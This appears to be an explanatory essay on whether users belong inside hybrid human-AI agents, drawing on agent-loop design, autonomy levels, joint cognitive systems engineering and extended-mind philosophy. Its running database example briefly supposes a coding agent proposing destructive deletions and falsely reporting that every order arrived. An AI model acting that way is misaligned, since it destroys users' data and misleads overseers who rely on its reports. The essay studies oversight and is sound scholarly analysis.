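# Human users as components of hybrid human-AI agents

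## What it means for a user to be part of an agent

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands and searches the web, and each result affects what it does next. A person usually sets the task, answers questions along the way and approves the riskier steps. Engineers, philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether that person is part of the agent. If so, the agent is a hybrid agent, with both a human and an AI system among its parts. The disagreement matters in practice because many assurances that an AI system is safe depend on the human who supervises it.

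The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) compares Anthropic's definition, in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use, with that of the software company LangChain, in which a model decides the control flow of an application. Bent proposes three minimum requirements: a measurable effect on the surroundings, pursuit of a goal over several steps, and some record of state that persists between interactions. These requirements would exclude a basic chatbot, but they do not specify where an agent ends. An older definition from the study of living systems is more useful for understanding how a user can be part of an agent. It defines an agent as a system with a boundary that originates its own actions and adapts them in pursuit of a goal.

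### The agent loop and its parts

Suppose a developer at an online shop has to move the customer database to a new server. She types the request into a coding agent and approves its commands as they appear.

Her request starts an agent loop, a cycle in which a language model chooses a step, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a description of the folders it may write to, rules for when to ask the user's permission, the current directory and, last, the developer's sentence. A server converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model then generates more tokens, which are converted back into text. This text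 is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the tables in the old database. If it is a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It stops when the model produces a plain message, such as a report that the shop now runs on the new server, and control returns to the developer.

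The user approves or refuses a command after the model requests it and before the software executes it. The command runs only if she approves it. If she refuses, her refusal is added to the text from which the model continues.

People tend to use the word "agent" for several parts of the loop without distinguishing them. One part is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that don't change during the job. Codex doesn't rely on the server to remember earlier requests, so any continuity in the job comes from the text that the software resends each time. The weights alone would not meet Bent's requirements for an agent, because they keep no record and act on nothing. Another part is the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and permissions. Bolin calls it both the "harness" and "our agent". A third part is the character the model plays.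 In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish the network from "the Assistant", the character whose replies the network generates in the dialogue. They think it sensible to ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant even where it would be doubtful to ascribe them to the network.

That separation comes from simulator theory, which several writers developed from 2022 onward. On this theory, a model that has learned to predict text is more like a set of physical laws than a creature. It can generate a helpful assistant, a villain or two people arguing, and the goals belong to those characters. Marks and colleagues lay out a range of views on how far this holds for current assistants, without settling on one. At one end, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it is a neutral engine, and all the goal-seeking belongs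 to the character. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues instead that a user's conversation partner is a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of that conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. Either way, some of what makes the agent the particular agent it is lies in the text, part of which the user wrote, and this is why some people look for the agent outside the model.

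### Five roles for the developer

An agent's design determines how much of the work the user does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and treats it as a choice developers make separately from the agent's capability. The paper distinguishes five roles for the user, and the same model with the same tools could support any of them. The right-hand column applies these roles to the database.

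| Role of the user | What the user controls | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The plan, and every action the agent suggests | Works out the order of the move, asks for a script or a query when she wants one, and approves each command before it runs |
| Collaborator | A share of the plan and of the work, with the power to take over | Edits the agent's plan, hands over the copying, keeps the final switch for herself, and steps in if the agent goes in circles |
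| Consultant | Direction and preferences, by message | Tells the agent how long the shop may be offline and which tables matter most; can pause it and request changes |
| Approver | Consequential actions, and obstacles the agent cannot clear alone | Supplies the password for the new server and signs off on deleting the old database |
| Observer | An emergency off-switch | Reads the activity log and can stop the whole job |

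In this scheme, the agent consults an approver only at obstacles and consequential actions, some of which the user can list beforehand. A developer who must say yes to every suggested command therefore has the control of an operator, even though she is "approving" in the everyday sense. The developer in the example falls between the two roles, because she left the plan to the agent, as an approver would, but nothing runs without her consent. Her role could also change during a session, from approving every command to only watching a log. Bolin notes that a Codex user can change the approval setting mid-conversation, and the scaffold then adds a new message about permissions to the prompt.

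Feng and colleagues define an agent as a compound of software and models, and the user as whoever issues the initial request, which places the user outside the agent. Their own discussion of risk shows the limits of this definition. They compare an agent that can earn revenue unaided with one that fails alone but succeeds once a user gives a simple approval. The second would be rated much safer if the software were tested by itself, but they argue that the risks are similar in practice.

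### Agency relative to a frame

According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), the system alone does not determine where the line between agent and user falls. The paper restates a 2009 definition of agency by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde as four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal in response to what happens to it. The paper argues that checking any of these conditions requires a prior commitment that the system does not supply. A reference frame is the set of those commitments.

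An agent's boundary can depend on its activity, as the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick illustrates. The stick can reasonably count as part of what the person acts and perceives with when they use it to feel their way along a dark path, but not when they carry it home as firewood. The boundary of a software agent is similarly flexible. One can draw it around a whole neural network or only around its last few layers, and this choice changes quantities that researchers compute for the agent, such as its best policy.

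The other conditions also depend on choices made by whoever applies them. A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its own fall, but the result of a formal test for the source of an action depends on which variables the tester includes in the causal model. Goals are too easy to attribute. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees". A fixed rule that maps each input to an output seems adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

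We can draw the agent's boundary in the database job in two ways. The narrower boundary includes only the model and the scaffold, so the developer is part of the environment, along with the servers. Her approvals are inputs to the agent, just as error messages are. The agent's actions are the commands it requests, and its goal is the task as she typed it. When she refuses a command and the model produces a less drastic one, the agent has adapted to her.

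The wide boundary includes the user. Her approval of a command is then a step inside the agent, and a command she refuses never becomes one of the agent's actions. The agent's goal also changes to include wishes she did not type, such as that no customer should lose an order. When she refuses a bad command, the agent is correcting itself rather than being obstructed.

The choice of boundary also changes the measured rate of destructive actions. Suppose the model requests forty commands, two of which would destroy orders that have no backup, and the developer stops one of the two. If the agent is the model alone, it took forty actions and two were destructive, which is 5 per cent. If the agent includes the developer, it took thirty-nine actions and one was destructive, or about 2.6 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a vendor who reports the second as a property of the software is counting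 the developer's intervention as part of the software's performance.

### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

The worry is that this makes the question empty, because whether the user is part of the agent depends on where we choose to draw the boundary. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary". Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, collect several objections to accounts that leave such choices to an observer. One is that if an agent needs an outside agent to draw its boundary, that outside agent needs another, and so on in a regress. The 2009 definition avoided this by requiring a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings, but the version Abel and colleagues use omits that requirement. The developer plausibly meets it. A coding agent hardly does, since other people choose the settings that determine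 what it may access, and the pair meets it only through her, if at all. Ohmura and colleagues add that verdicts will vary with the kind of agency an observer has in mind, and that predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent does not explain the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

The best reply is that frames can do better or worse at prediction. Abel and colleagues mention this as a possible principle for choosing among them and leave it for later work, but others have parts of it in hand. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out a score for a single system. They compare two descriptions of its behaviour, one as a device that follows a table of responses and one as an agent that pursues some goal. If D is the probability that a weighted mixture of devices gives to the observed behaviour, and G the probability that a mixture of goal-seekers gives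 to it, then, with even odds at the start,

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

A falling stone scores low, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not predict the shape of its path. AlphaGo plausibly scores high, because "it wants to win at go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. But the method takes the system's boundaries as given, so it cannot by itself determine whether the developer belongs inside them. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) outlines the missing step, in which observers search through the subsets of a system for one that they can treat as an agent with a goal. In this account, observers who see agency everywhere predict badly.

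*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies the idea to groups. It counts a group as one agent when treating the group's joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts that behaviour. Its introductory example is a learning algorithm with two parts, an actor that chooses whatever action a critic scores highly and a critic whose only objective is accurate scores. Neither part maximises the real reward, but together they behave like something that does. The paper requires the simple one-agent model to summarise the detailed two-part model while preserving its causal relationships. Because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes fits any behaviour, the paper reserves the term "non-trivial" for agents whose behaviour differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

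A model that proposes commands and a developer who judges them resemble an actor and a critic, and one could test them in the same way. One could replace the developer with a script that approves everything. If the databases fare just as well, including her in the agent improved no prediction. If they fare worse, she matters, but that alone doesn't make her part of the agent, since a firewall also changes which commands succeed and nobody considers it part of an agent. She is part of the agent only if a single goal predicts both what the software proposes and what she allows, and continues to predict them when circumstances change.

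Many approval clicks seem to me to fall short of this condition, while some close collaborations quite likely meet it. The condition answers the objection about arbitrariness, though the right frame still depends on the question. Someone forecasting the next command can mostly treat the developer as part of the environment, but someone who wants to know whether the orders will survive has to model her too. The objection about mechanism is harder to answer. A causal model of the pair goes further than a record of past behaviour, but Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency.

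### Three claims that a user is part of the agent

Part of the disagreement is about what "part of the agent" asserts. The most modest claim is about the unit of study, that to understand or improve how database moves go, one should study the developer and the software together. The evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose does this. Testers first run the agent alone, then add user involvement round by round until it passes some threshold, and record the least involvement that sufficed. One can accept this method without supposing that the pair has a mind or even a goal, just as road engineers can study traffic jams without supposing that the jams have goals.

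The literal claim is that the user and the model together are one agent, with its own boundary, actions, goal and adaptation. This claim needs the stronger evidence that Jørgensen and colleagues ask for, and it can be false even when it makes sense to study the pair as a unit. For example, if the developer wants to keep the orders safe, but the model's commands are predictable only as attempts to finish the task, then the pair has two goals. A designer still has good reason to study the developer and the model together, because their goals conflict.

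A claim about responsibility is a moral or legal judgement, so successful prediction cannot establish it. If the old database is deleted with a day's orders in it after the developer said yes, predicting the pair's behaviour well does not show that the blame falls on the pair, or on her as its human member. Ohmura and colleagues distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and being oneself the origin of an act. They observe that philosophers who discuss morality and free will usually assume the fourth level, whereas most methods that infer agency from behaviour start from the first. Responsibility does not establish joint agency either. A parent may owe a neighbour for a broken window without having thrown the ball or formed one agent with the child who did.

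The main views of human users and AI agents differ partly in the kind of claim they make. Engineers who treat a human and a machine as a joint cognitive system are mainly choosing a unit of study. Philosophers who defend the extended mind make a literal claim, but it is about the person's mind, not about a new agent made up of the person and the machine.

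## The view that human and machine form one system

Problems in control rooms led engineers to start treating a person and a machine as one unit. By the 1970s computers had taken over much of the manual control of industrial plants, and the people in charge mostly watched, planned and dealt with faults. Some of the new equipment served them badly, as the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island showed in 1979. In *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Baxter (2011) traces the field of cognitive systems engineering to growing complexity, badly deployed technology, and models that treated people as simple processors of information. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded the field with a 1983 paper and restated their approach in their book *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005). They proposed analysing and designing human and machine together as a joint cognitive system, a single goal-directed unit.

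Earlier versions of the idea appeared in computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider hoped that people and computers would work together closely enough to think in ways that neither could alone. Two years later, Douglas Engelbart argued that efforts to improve human thinking should address the whole system of a trained person with their language, tools and methods. Hollnagel and Woods focused more on whether people and machines can stay in control of a process when something unexpected happens.

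### What counts as a cognitive system

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and modify its actions. People qualify, and Woods thought computers were beginning to. He also included a third kind, which he credited to the 1983 paper, consisting of a human and an artificial cognitive system working as a whole.

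The 2005 book gives a less demanding definition of a cognitive system, which doesn't mention self-knowledge or anything else that goes on inside the system. In the wording quoted by Bade (2008) in *Cognitive systems*, such a system modifies its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". An anti-entropic end is order that would decay if nobody maintained it, such as a steady reactor temperature or an aircraft's course.

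The difference matters when the developer uses a coding agent to move her shop's customer database. Under the 1985 definition, someone has to decide whether the agent has knowledge about itself, which is hard to settle. Under the 2005 definition, it is enough that the agent reads an error message, tries another command and gets the orders to the new server. A sceptic could still say that the agent is giving a fixed response to new input, not changing its behaviour through experience. Abel and colleagues raised this dispute about adaptation.

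As Sanderson (2017) explains in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, a joint cognitive system is a cognitive system plus at least one other cognitive system, object or rule that it uses in its work. A person alone doesn't qualify, but two people do, and so does a person with a tool. A cook with a knife would therefore count. In practice, Baxter notes, the field concentrates on joint systems with at least one of three features: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable, or the process runs at a pace its user doesn't set. The database job has all three. The move needs a plan, the developer can't foresee which command the model will output next, and customers keep placing orders while the tables copy.

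Hollnagel and Woods describe what happens inside a joint system as "co-agency" rather than "interaction". An analyst who studies interaction starts with two complete things and an interface between them, so the natural remedy for any problem is a better screen. Studying co-agency means first identifying what the human and machine accomplish together, such as keeping an aircraft clear of a storm, and then asking how each contributes. An example in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations* (Harris, 2013) shows why this helps. The weather radar displays a storm ahead, and the first officer consults the charts for another route. The captain sees this and realises, before either has spoken, that they will have to change course. A study of how well pilots read the radar screen would miss that the captain found out by watching the first officer.

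According to Sanderson, Woods held for the same reason that researchers cannot study people, artefacts and the outside world separately and add up the results. They have to watch qualified people meet realistic demands with representative tools. A benchmark score for the coding agent and a separate test of the developer's skill would therefore give little evidence of how the two will handle a live database.

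### Where the boundary goes

Hollnagel and Woods decide what belongs to a joint system by asking whether a part's functions matter to the system's ability to maintain control, and whether the system can effectively control that part. The boundary therefore doesn't depend on where a person's body or a machine's casing ends. A part that meets both criteria belongs to the system, while one that matters but can't be controlled belongs to the environment. A part that the system can control but that doesn't matter may be included or excluded, and a part that meets neither criterion is left out of the description.

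Where the system's boundary lies depends on the purpose of the analysis. For someone studying how a pilot flies, the aircraft is inside the boundary because the pilot relies on it and can control it. The weather greatly affects the flight, but it is outside because the pilot can't control it. Air traffic controllers are outside too. But the Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that the boundary around crew and aircraft has to expand if the subject is the data link through which pilots and controllers exchange messages. The controllers are then part of the system.

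A change in working arrangements can also shift the boundary. Under "free flight", crews would choose more of their own routes and take over some of the work of keeping aircraft apart. Hollnagel (2007), in *Flight decks and free flight*, concluded that this would considerably change the boundaries of the joint systems and the demands on control. He thought researchers should understand those changes before asking how well pilots would perform.

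Suppose the purpose in the database example is to find out whether every order will reach the new server. The model and its scaffold are inside the boundary. The two databases are also inside, as the aircraft is with its pilot, because the developer and the software can start, stop and alter them. Customers are outside because their orders matter but arrive at times the developer and the software can't control. The company that hosts the model is also outside, because an outage there would halt the job and the developer could do nothing about it. The colour scheme of her terminal doesn't affect whether orders reach the server, so it can be included or left out.

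Under this rule, if the developer approves every command without reading it, her approvals make no difference to whether the move stays under control. As an approver, she is then as optional as the colour scheme, though she still set the task and can still stop it. On this view, a user in the agent loop is part of the joint system only if what she does there affects control.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

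*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), by the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, is the best-known demonstration that a joint system can do something no member does alone. As an airliner slows to land, the crew must extend the slats and flaps on its wings to keep enough lift. Each setting has its own minimum safe speed, which varies with the aircraft's weight, so the crew needs a new set of speeds for every landing.

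Before the descent, the crew calculates the aircraft's landing weight. The pilot who is not flying finds the card for that weight in a booklet of printed speeds and puts it where both pilots can see it. Each pilot then sets small markers, called speed bugs, at the speeds on the card around the rim of an airspeed dial. They check their settings against the card and each other's. Later, as the aircraft slows, the pilot who is flying watches the needle approach a bug and calls for the next flap setting. Neither pilot has to recall a number, because they can see the gap between the needle and the marker.

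The pilots remember how to use the cards, what each bug means and roughly what speeds to expect. But the exact speeds for this landing are on the card and the two dials, so they remain available even if both pilots forget them. If someone knocked a bug out of place, the cockpit could get a speed wrong even if both pilots had excellent memories. Hutchins concluded that even a complete theory of individual memory would not explain how the cockpit remembers, because so much of the work happens outside any individual. Harris adds that spreading the speeds across people, cards, instruments and procedures made the system more resilient.

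The memory of the database move is similarly spread out, and no one part of the system holds everything the job needs. The record of which tables have moved is in the text that the scaffold sends back to the model at each step, while only the developer may know that the shop's accountant still runs a monthly report from one of the old tables. Harris argues that machines needn't reveal how they do something, but the people in the system need to know what the machines are doing. Pilots can check a bug in the cockpit at a glance, but a transcript can contain the information people need without their learning it, because hardly anyone will reread several hundred steps.

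### Why the whole should beat its parts

The usual way to judge an automated adviser in the 1980s was to count how often its answers were right. Woods thought this measured the wrong system. He proposed to judge the human and the machine together, and to call the combination effective only if it does better than either could alone. If H is the success rate of the human alone, M that of the machine alone and J that of the two together, the standard is

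J > max(H, M).

Suppose that, out of 100 such moves, the developer alone would complete 90 without losing an order, the coding agent alone 95, and the two together 93. The pair fails the standard because it does worse than the agent alone, even though a vendor could truthfully say that the agent improved the developer's results. Chess teams of humans and computers later became the most famous test of whether a pair can meet this standard.

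A pair can fail even when both members are good, so Woods considered their configuration (who does what and who controls the exchange) critical to performance. He cited models of an automated monitor followed by a human decision maker, in which the joint result could be much better or much worse than the monitor's own. He also drew on Alty and Coombs's studies of people who asked an adviser for help with a university computer. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts and announced a solution with little explanation. The solution usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

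This evidence is weaker than it looks because the users in the successful sessions were experienced and had a task of their own, so the sessions differed in the users' expertise as well as in who had control. But the comparison supports a narrower point that Woods also makes, that the human and the machine usually have partial and overlapping knowledge, and a good arrangement uses both. His main example of a bad arrangement is a computer consultant that gives its user a finished answer to accept or reject.

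On this account, a good adviser warns of side effects, points out missing prerequisites and answers questions such as "what would happen if?". A coding agent that worked this way would tell the developer that some reports still depend on the old database, and ask about them before proposing to delete anything. The same model could instead show her the deletion command with yes and no buttons. She would probably mention the accountant's report if the agent asked about the reports, but quite possibly not if it only showed her the buttons.

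Woods wanted designers to begin with the weak point in the existing work. If people tend to settle too early on one explanation of a fault, a machine that offers its own explanation might make them consider more possibilities or narrow their search further. He also distinguished a redundant arrangement, in which the human solves the same problem as the machine and compares answers, from a diverse one, in which the two contribute different things. In his view, which arrangement is more reliable depends on the case. Redundancy might suit a job in which people have memory lapses.

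Bade sets out a related distinction from the 2005 book, between using a machine as an amplifier and using it as an interpreter. An amplifier extends what the operator can do to the process, and the operator still experiences the process through it. An interpreter handles all communication with the process, so the operator experiences mainly the machine's account of it. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to aim for amplifiers. They warned that more sophisticated computers would push people towards relying on interpreters, whose users may end up with only shallow knowledge of the process. A developer who runs her own query to count the orders on the new server is using the software as an amplifier. If she reads only the agent's message that the move succeeded, she is using the agent as an interpreter. Current coding agents make this second use much easier, since they can carry out hundreds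 of steps and then summarise them in a paragraph.

### Applications to AI

Much of the recent work in this tradition concerns aviation and emergency operations, not software agents. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) studied how flight crews deal with unexpected events in simulated Boeing 747 and Airbus A330 flights, and treated the crew and the automation as one joint system. They used Hollnagel's Extended Control Model, which divides control into four simultaneous activities: making small corrections, carrying out short-term plans, monitoring the overall situation and setting goals. In the database job, the coding agent makes the corrections and carries out most of the plans, and the developer sets the goal. It is less clear who monitors the overall situation, since the developer and the agent may each be relying on the other to do it.

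*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) argues that standard models of automation are too narrow because they assume one person, one machine and a well-defined task. In hospitals, emergency services and military operations, people step in and out of each other's roles as events require. The paper predicts that, as the abilities of machines and people increasingly overlap, work with AI will need the same flexibility and become more collaborative and less supervisory. It doesn't claim that AI systems have the qualities of human team members. Its conclusion about AI rests partly on analogy, since much of its evidence comes from field studies of human teams. It still identifies a weakness in any scheme that gives the developer one role for the whole job, because she may need to take over the copying at two in the morning and hand it back an hour later.

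Air traffic controllers have taken up the approach. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from the international federation of controllers' associations, opposes plans to move controllers from active control to monitoring as AI is introduced. It recommends that designers, operators and technology form one joint system, in which the technology amplifies human strengths. The federation has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the worry that people who only monitor a system lose their skills is much older than the current plans.

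For AI agents of the kind the developer uses, the evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose comes closest to Woods's standard. It differs from that standard because it measures how little help the software needs. An agent could need almost no help and still do worse with a user than without one.

### Whether the joint system has goals of its own

None of this shows that the developer and the software together are an agent. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, points out that Hutchins makes both the modest claim about the unit of study and the literal claim of joint agency. Hutchins's main example was a navy navigation team, whose members take bearings on landmarks, pass them on by telephone and plot the ship's position on a chart. He attributed memory, error detection and even confirmation bias to the team with its instruments.

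Others accept only the modest claim. The philosopher Robert Rupert has argued that a person's thinking may depend heavily on external aids even if those aids are not part of the thinker. Critics can also explain the navigation team's success by what its members know and tell each other. The plotter knows where the ship is, so there seems to be no need to treat the whole team as a further knower.

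Hollnagel and Woods can accept most of this. In the passage that Bade summarises, they write only that cognitive systems appear to have a purpose and that it makes practical sense to describe them so. They add that a joint system's purpose is often identical to that of its human part. Harris goes further and says that only humans can define a system's objectives. On this reading, the joint system is a way to organise an investigation, and the goals in it belong to people.

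The reply worked well for the machines these engineers were considering. An altimeter has no plans, and an autopilot holds the heading that a pilot selects. But a coding agent chooses its own intermediate steps, and its goal can differ from the developer's. Analysts using this approach can describe the resulting failure as poor coordination, but the approach explains less well why one part of the system was pursuing a different goal. An analyst who assumes from the start that the developer and agent share a single purpose may not look for that explanation.

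Hutchins places the boundary of a cognitive system where the density of interaction drops steeply, which gives a further reason to doubt that a coding agent and a user who approves its actions form one thinker. The model and the scaffold exchange thousands of words during the job, while the developer may contribute a few dozen approvals, so the steepest drop is between her and the software. Blomberg points out that the criterion also casts doubt on whether Hutchins's navigation team is one system, since its members speak over a low-bandwidth telephone line. A developer who argues with the agent about the plan and edits its scripts would have a much stronger claim to be part of the system.

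Blomberg tentatively suggests that real group agency might require representations that function in the system as a whole but that no member has as beliefs or thoughts. If there were any, an explanation in terms of the members' knowledge would be incomplete. The running record of copied tables could be one, since it affects which commands the developer has to judge and she may never read it. But someone who thinks the model has beliefs would say that the record informs them, and this would remove the case for a joint thinker.

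### How far the system extends and who answers for it

A system boundary that depends on the purpose of the analysis can also keep expanding. Harris describes Hollnagel's picture of an airliner's joint systems as the skins of an onion, each a proper unit of analysis for some question. IFATCA includes the designers in the system. By the same reasoning, the system doing the database job could include the shop's managers, the firm that trained the model and whoever wrote the backup policy.

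The engineers answer that the analyst's question limits what belongs in the system. *Work with technology some fundamental issues* calls the decision about how much to include "entirely pragmatic" and presents that as no cause for worry. This is reasonable for a designer, because a design will work badly if the boundary leaves out something important, and the designer can then redraw the boundary. It is less satisfactory when a vendor uses the joint system to make a claim about safety, because the vendor can choose the boundary after seeing the results. For the result to be strong evidence, the analyst would have to fix the question and the boundary before the test.

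The worry about responsibility is that if the joint system acts, nobody in particular seems to have acted. Some of the field's own language encourages this worry. Bade recalls that Hollnagel told a NATO conference in 1983 that "human error" does not refer to anything observable in the way that decision making does. Hollnagel's point was about explanation and doesn't imply that nobody is to blame. Investigators who stop at "the operator made a mistake" learn little about why the mistake was easy to make.

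When the engineers do discuss responsibility, they assign it to people, though not always to the same people. Woods puts the human problem solver in charge and gives the machine a role like a staff member's. *Work with technology some fundamental issues* defines the operator as the person responsible for the system's performance. IFATCA holds that people build technology as well as use it, so every failure is a human failure and the only question is how to divide responsibility among the people involved. Suppose the developer approved the deletion of the old database because of a summary that left out the day's orders. If the operator is responsible, the developer answers for the loss, whereas on IFATCA's view she may share responsibility with the people who designed the summary.

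## The view that the human is the agent and the AI extends the human

Engineers who treat the developer and her software as one system usually say that the goals are the developer's. This suggests a simpler description, in which the developer is the only agent in the database job and the software extends her. Philosophers of mind have defended a version of this idea since the 1990s, arguing that the tools people rely on can already be part of their minds. In 2023 some AI safety researchers recommended a way of working with language models in which only the human has goals. They called it cyborgism, and they thought that most uses of AI fell short of it.

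### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can work out whether a shape will fit by imagining it rotated or by pressing a button that rotates it on the screen. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button, and players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's rotation as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same thing outside the skull, and it would beg the question to exclude it from the player's thinking for that reason alone.

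Under what Clark calls the parity principle in *Memento's Revenge*, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking while it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to beliefs with two imaginary museum visitors. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. If Otto had a twin with an identical brain and a notebook that said 51st Street, the twin would have a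 different belief and walk to a different place.

The usual objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. Clark replies that one could say the same of Inga and her memory, but nobody does because the extra step doesn't help explain why she walked to 53rd Street. This reply works only if Otto uses the notebook as habitually as Inga uses her memory, so Clark and Chalmers require that the notebook be regularly available and in use, that its contents be easy to access, and that Otto automatically endorse what he finds there. They are unsure whether to also require that Otto consciously accepted the information at some point and recorded it for that reason.

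Clark's later version of the conditions specifies that automatic endorsement means the person should usually accept the information without the critical scrutiny they would give another person's opinion. A book in Clark's home library doesn't meet the conditions, and Clark thought that Google on a phone would fail the endorsement condition. Other people rarely qualify, though Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple might store some of the other's beliefs.

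Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself is best seen as an extended system that includes his notebook. Otto is still the only agent. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's later view that the organism remains "the core and currently the most active element" of such a system. This is plainly true of Otto and his notebook, but less clearly true of the database job, where the model may take hundreds of steps between the developer's messages. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* also suggests that the reverse is possible, with people extending a machine's cognition.

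In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) argues that humans naturally build thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. If he is right, a person who thinks with a language model is doing something people did long before computers. But people also use many tools that never become part of their minds, so Clark's claim doesn't settle whether a particular model is part of a particular user.

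### Whether a coupled thing is a part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a person's thinking because it interacts closely with that person. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells connect directly to a muscle and make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle.

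Adams and Aizawa propose two marks that distinguish cognitive processes from other kinds. First, a cognitive process involves "non-derived content", which is meaning that doesn't depend on a convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street only because readers share a convention, whereas Inga's memory of the street needs none. Second, a cognitive process has the right kind of causes. Human memory shows regularities, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list, and Adams and Aizawa doubt that people using notebooks, photo albums and pocket computers show similar ones.

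Clark disputes both points. He argues that someone who solves a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles is surely thinking, even though the overlap gets its meaning from a convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention fixes the meaning of circles on paper, and that a mental image of them may get its meaning in some other way. On causes, Clark replies that the brain itself probably contains a "motley crew" of mechanisms, so variety alone can't exclude the notebook. Adams and Aizawa accept that someone might find regularities covering brains and tools together, but say that Clark has not produced one. In a further reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributes much of the dispute to misunderstandings that hide a couple of real disagreements.

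The accusation of a fallacy is the weaker part of the objection. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the job of memory. Its always being in his pocket matters because it could not do that job if it were often missing. In *Cognitive Spread*, Maher and Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote with Aizawa) also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they think the objection raises a good question about when thinking does spread across a closely coupled system. They answer that it does so only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. The developer and her coding agent hardly meet that condition, since the developer has to answer to the shop if the agent falsely reports that every order has arrived.

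The objection does succeed against the looser claim that a coding agent is part of a developer's mind because she uses it all day. That use shows only that the agent and her mind are coupled.

Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. They pointed out that consumer electronics could not process language, recognise faces in varied conditions or do what a brain does when a person drives, and took this as a sign that brains process information differently. Machines now do all three. Adams and Aizawa could still say that machines do these things in a different way, or that the meaning of a model's text comes from the people who wrote its training data. If a model did have meanings of its own, it would pass a test that the notebook fails, but it would also look more like a second thinker than like a part of the first. Their criterion therefore does little to support the claim that an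 AI extends its user.

### Automatic endorsement and careful use

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the conditions for an extended mind also conflict with good advice about using AI. One condition is that the user accepts what the resource provides without checking it, as Otto does with his notebook. But a sensible person checks a language model's output, at least on important matters, because models can be wrong while sounding sure. In research from 2024 that Margondai and colleagues cite, models mostly put their confidence at between 80 and 100 per cent whether or not they were right. Margondai and colleagues conclude that someone who uses a model well is consulting it, not extending their mind in the classical sense. The model meets the condition only if the user accepts its output unchecked, which researchers on automation bias warn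 against.

The conflict is worse if we keep a condition that Clark and Chalmers were unsure about, which is that the person must have accepted the information before it was recorded. Otto had accepted each entry before he wrote it down, but nobody accepted the model's answer before it appeared on the screen. The condition would allow the developer's own file of server names to be part of her memory but exclude the model's advice about the same servers.

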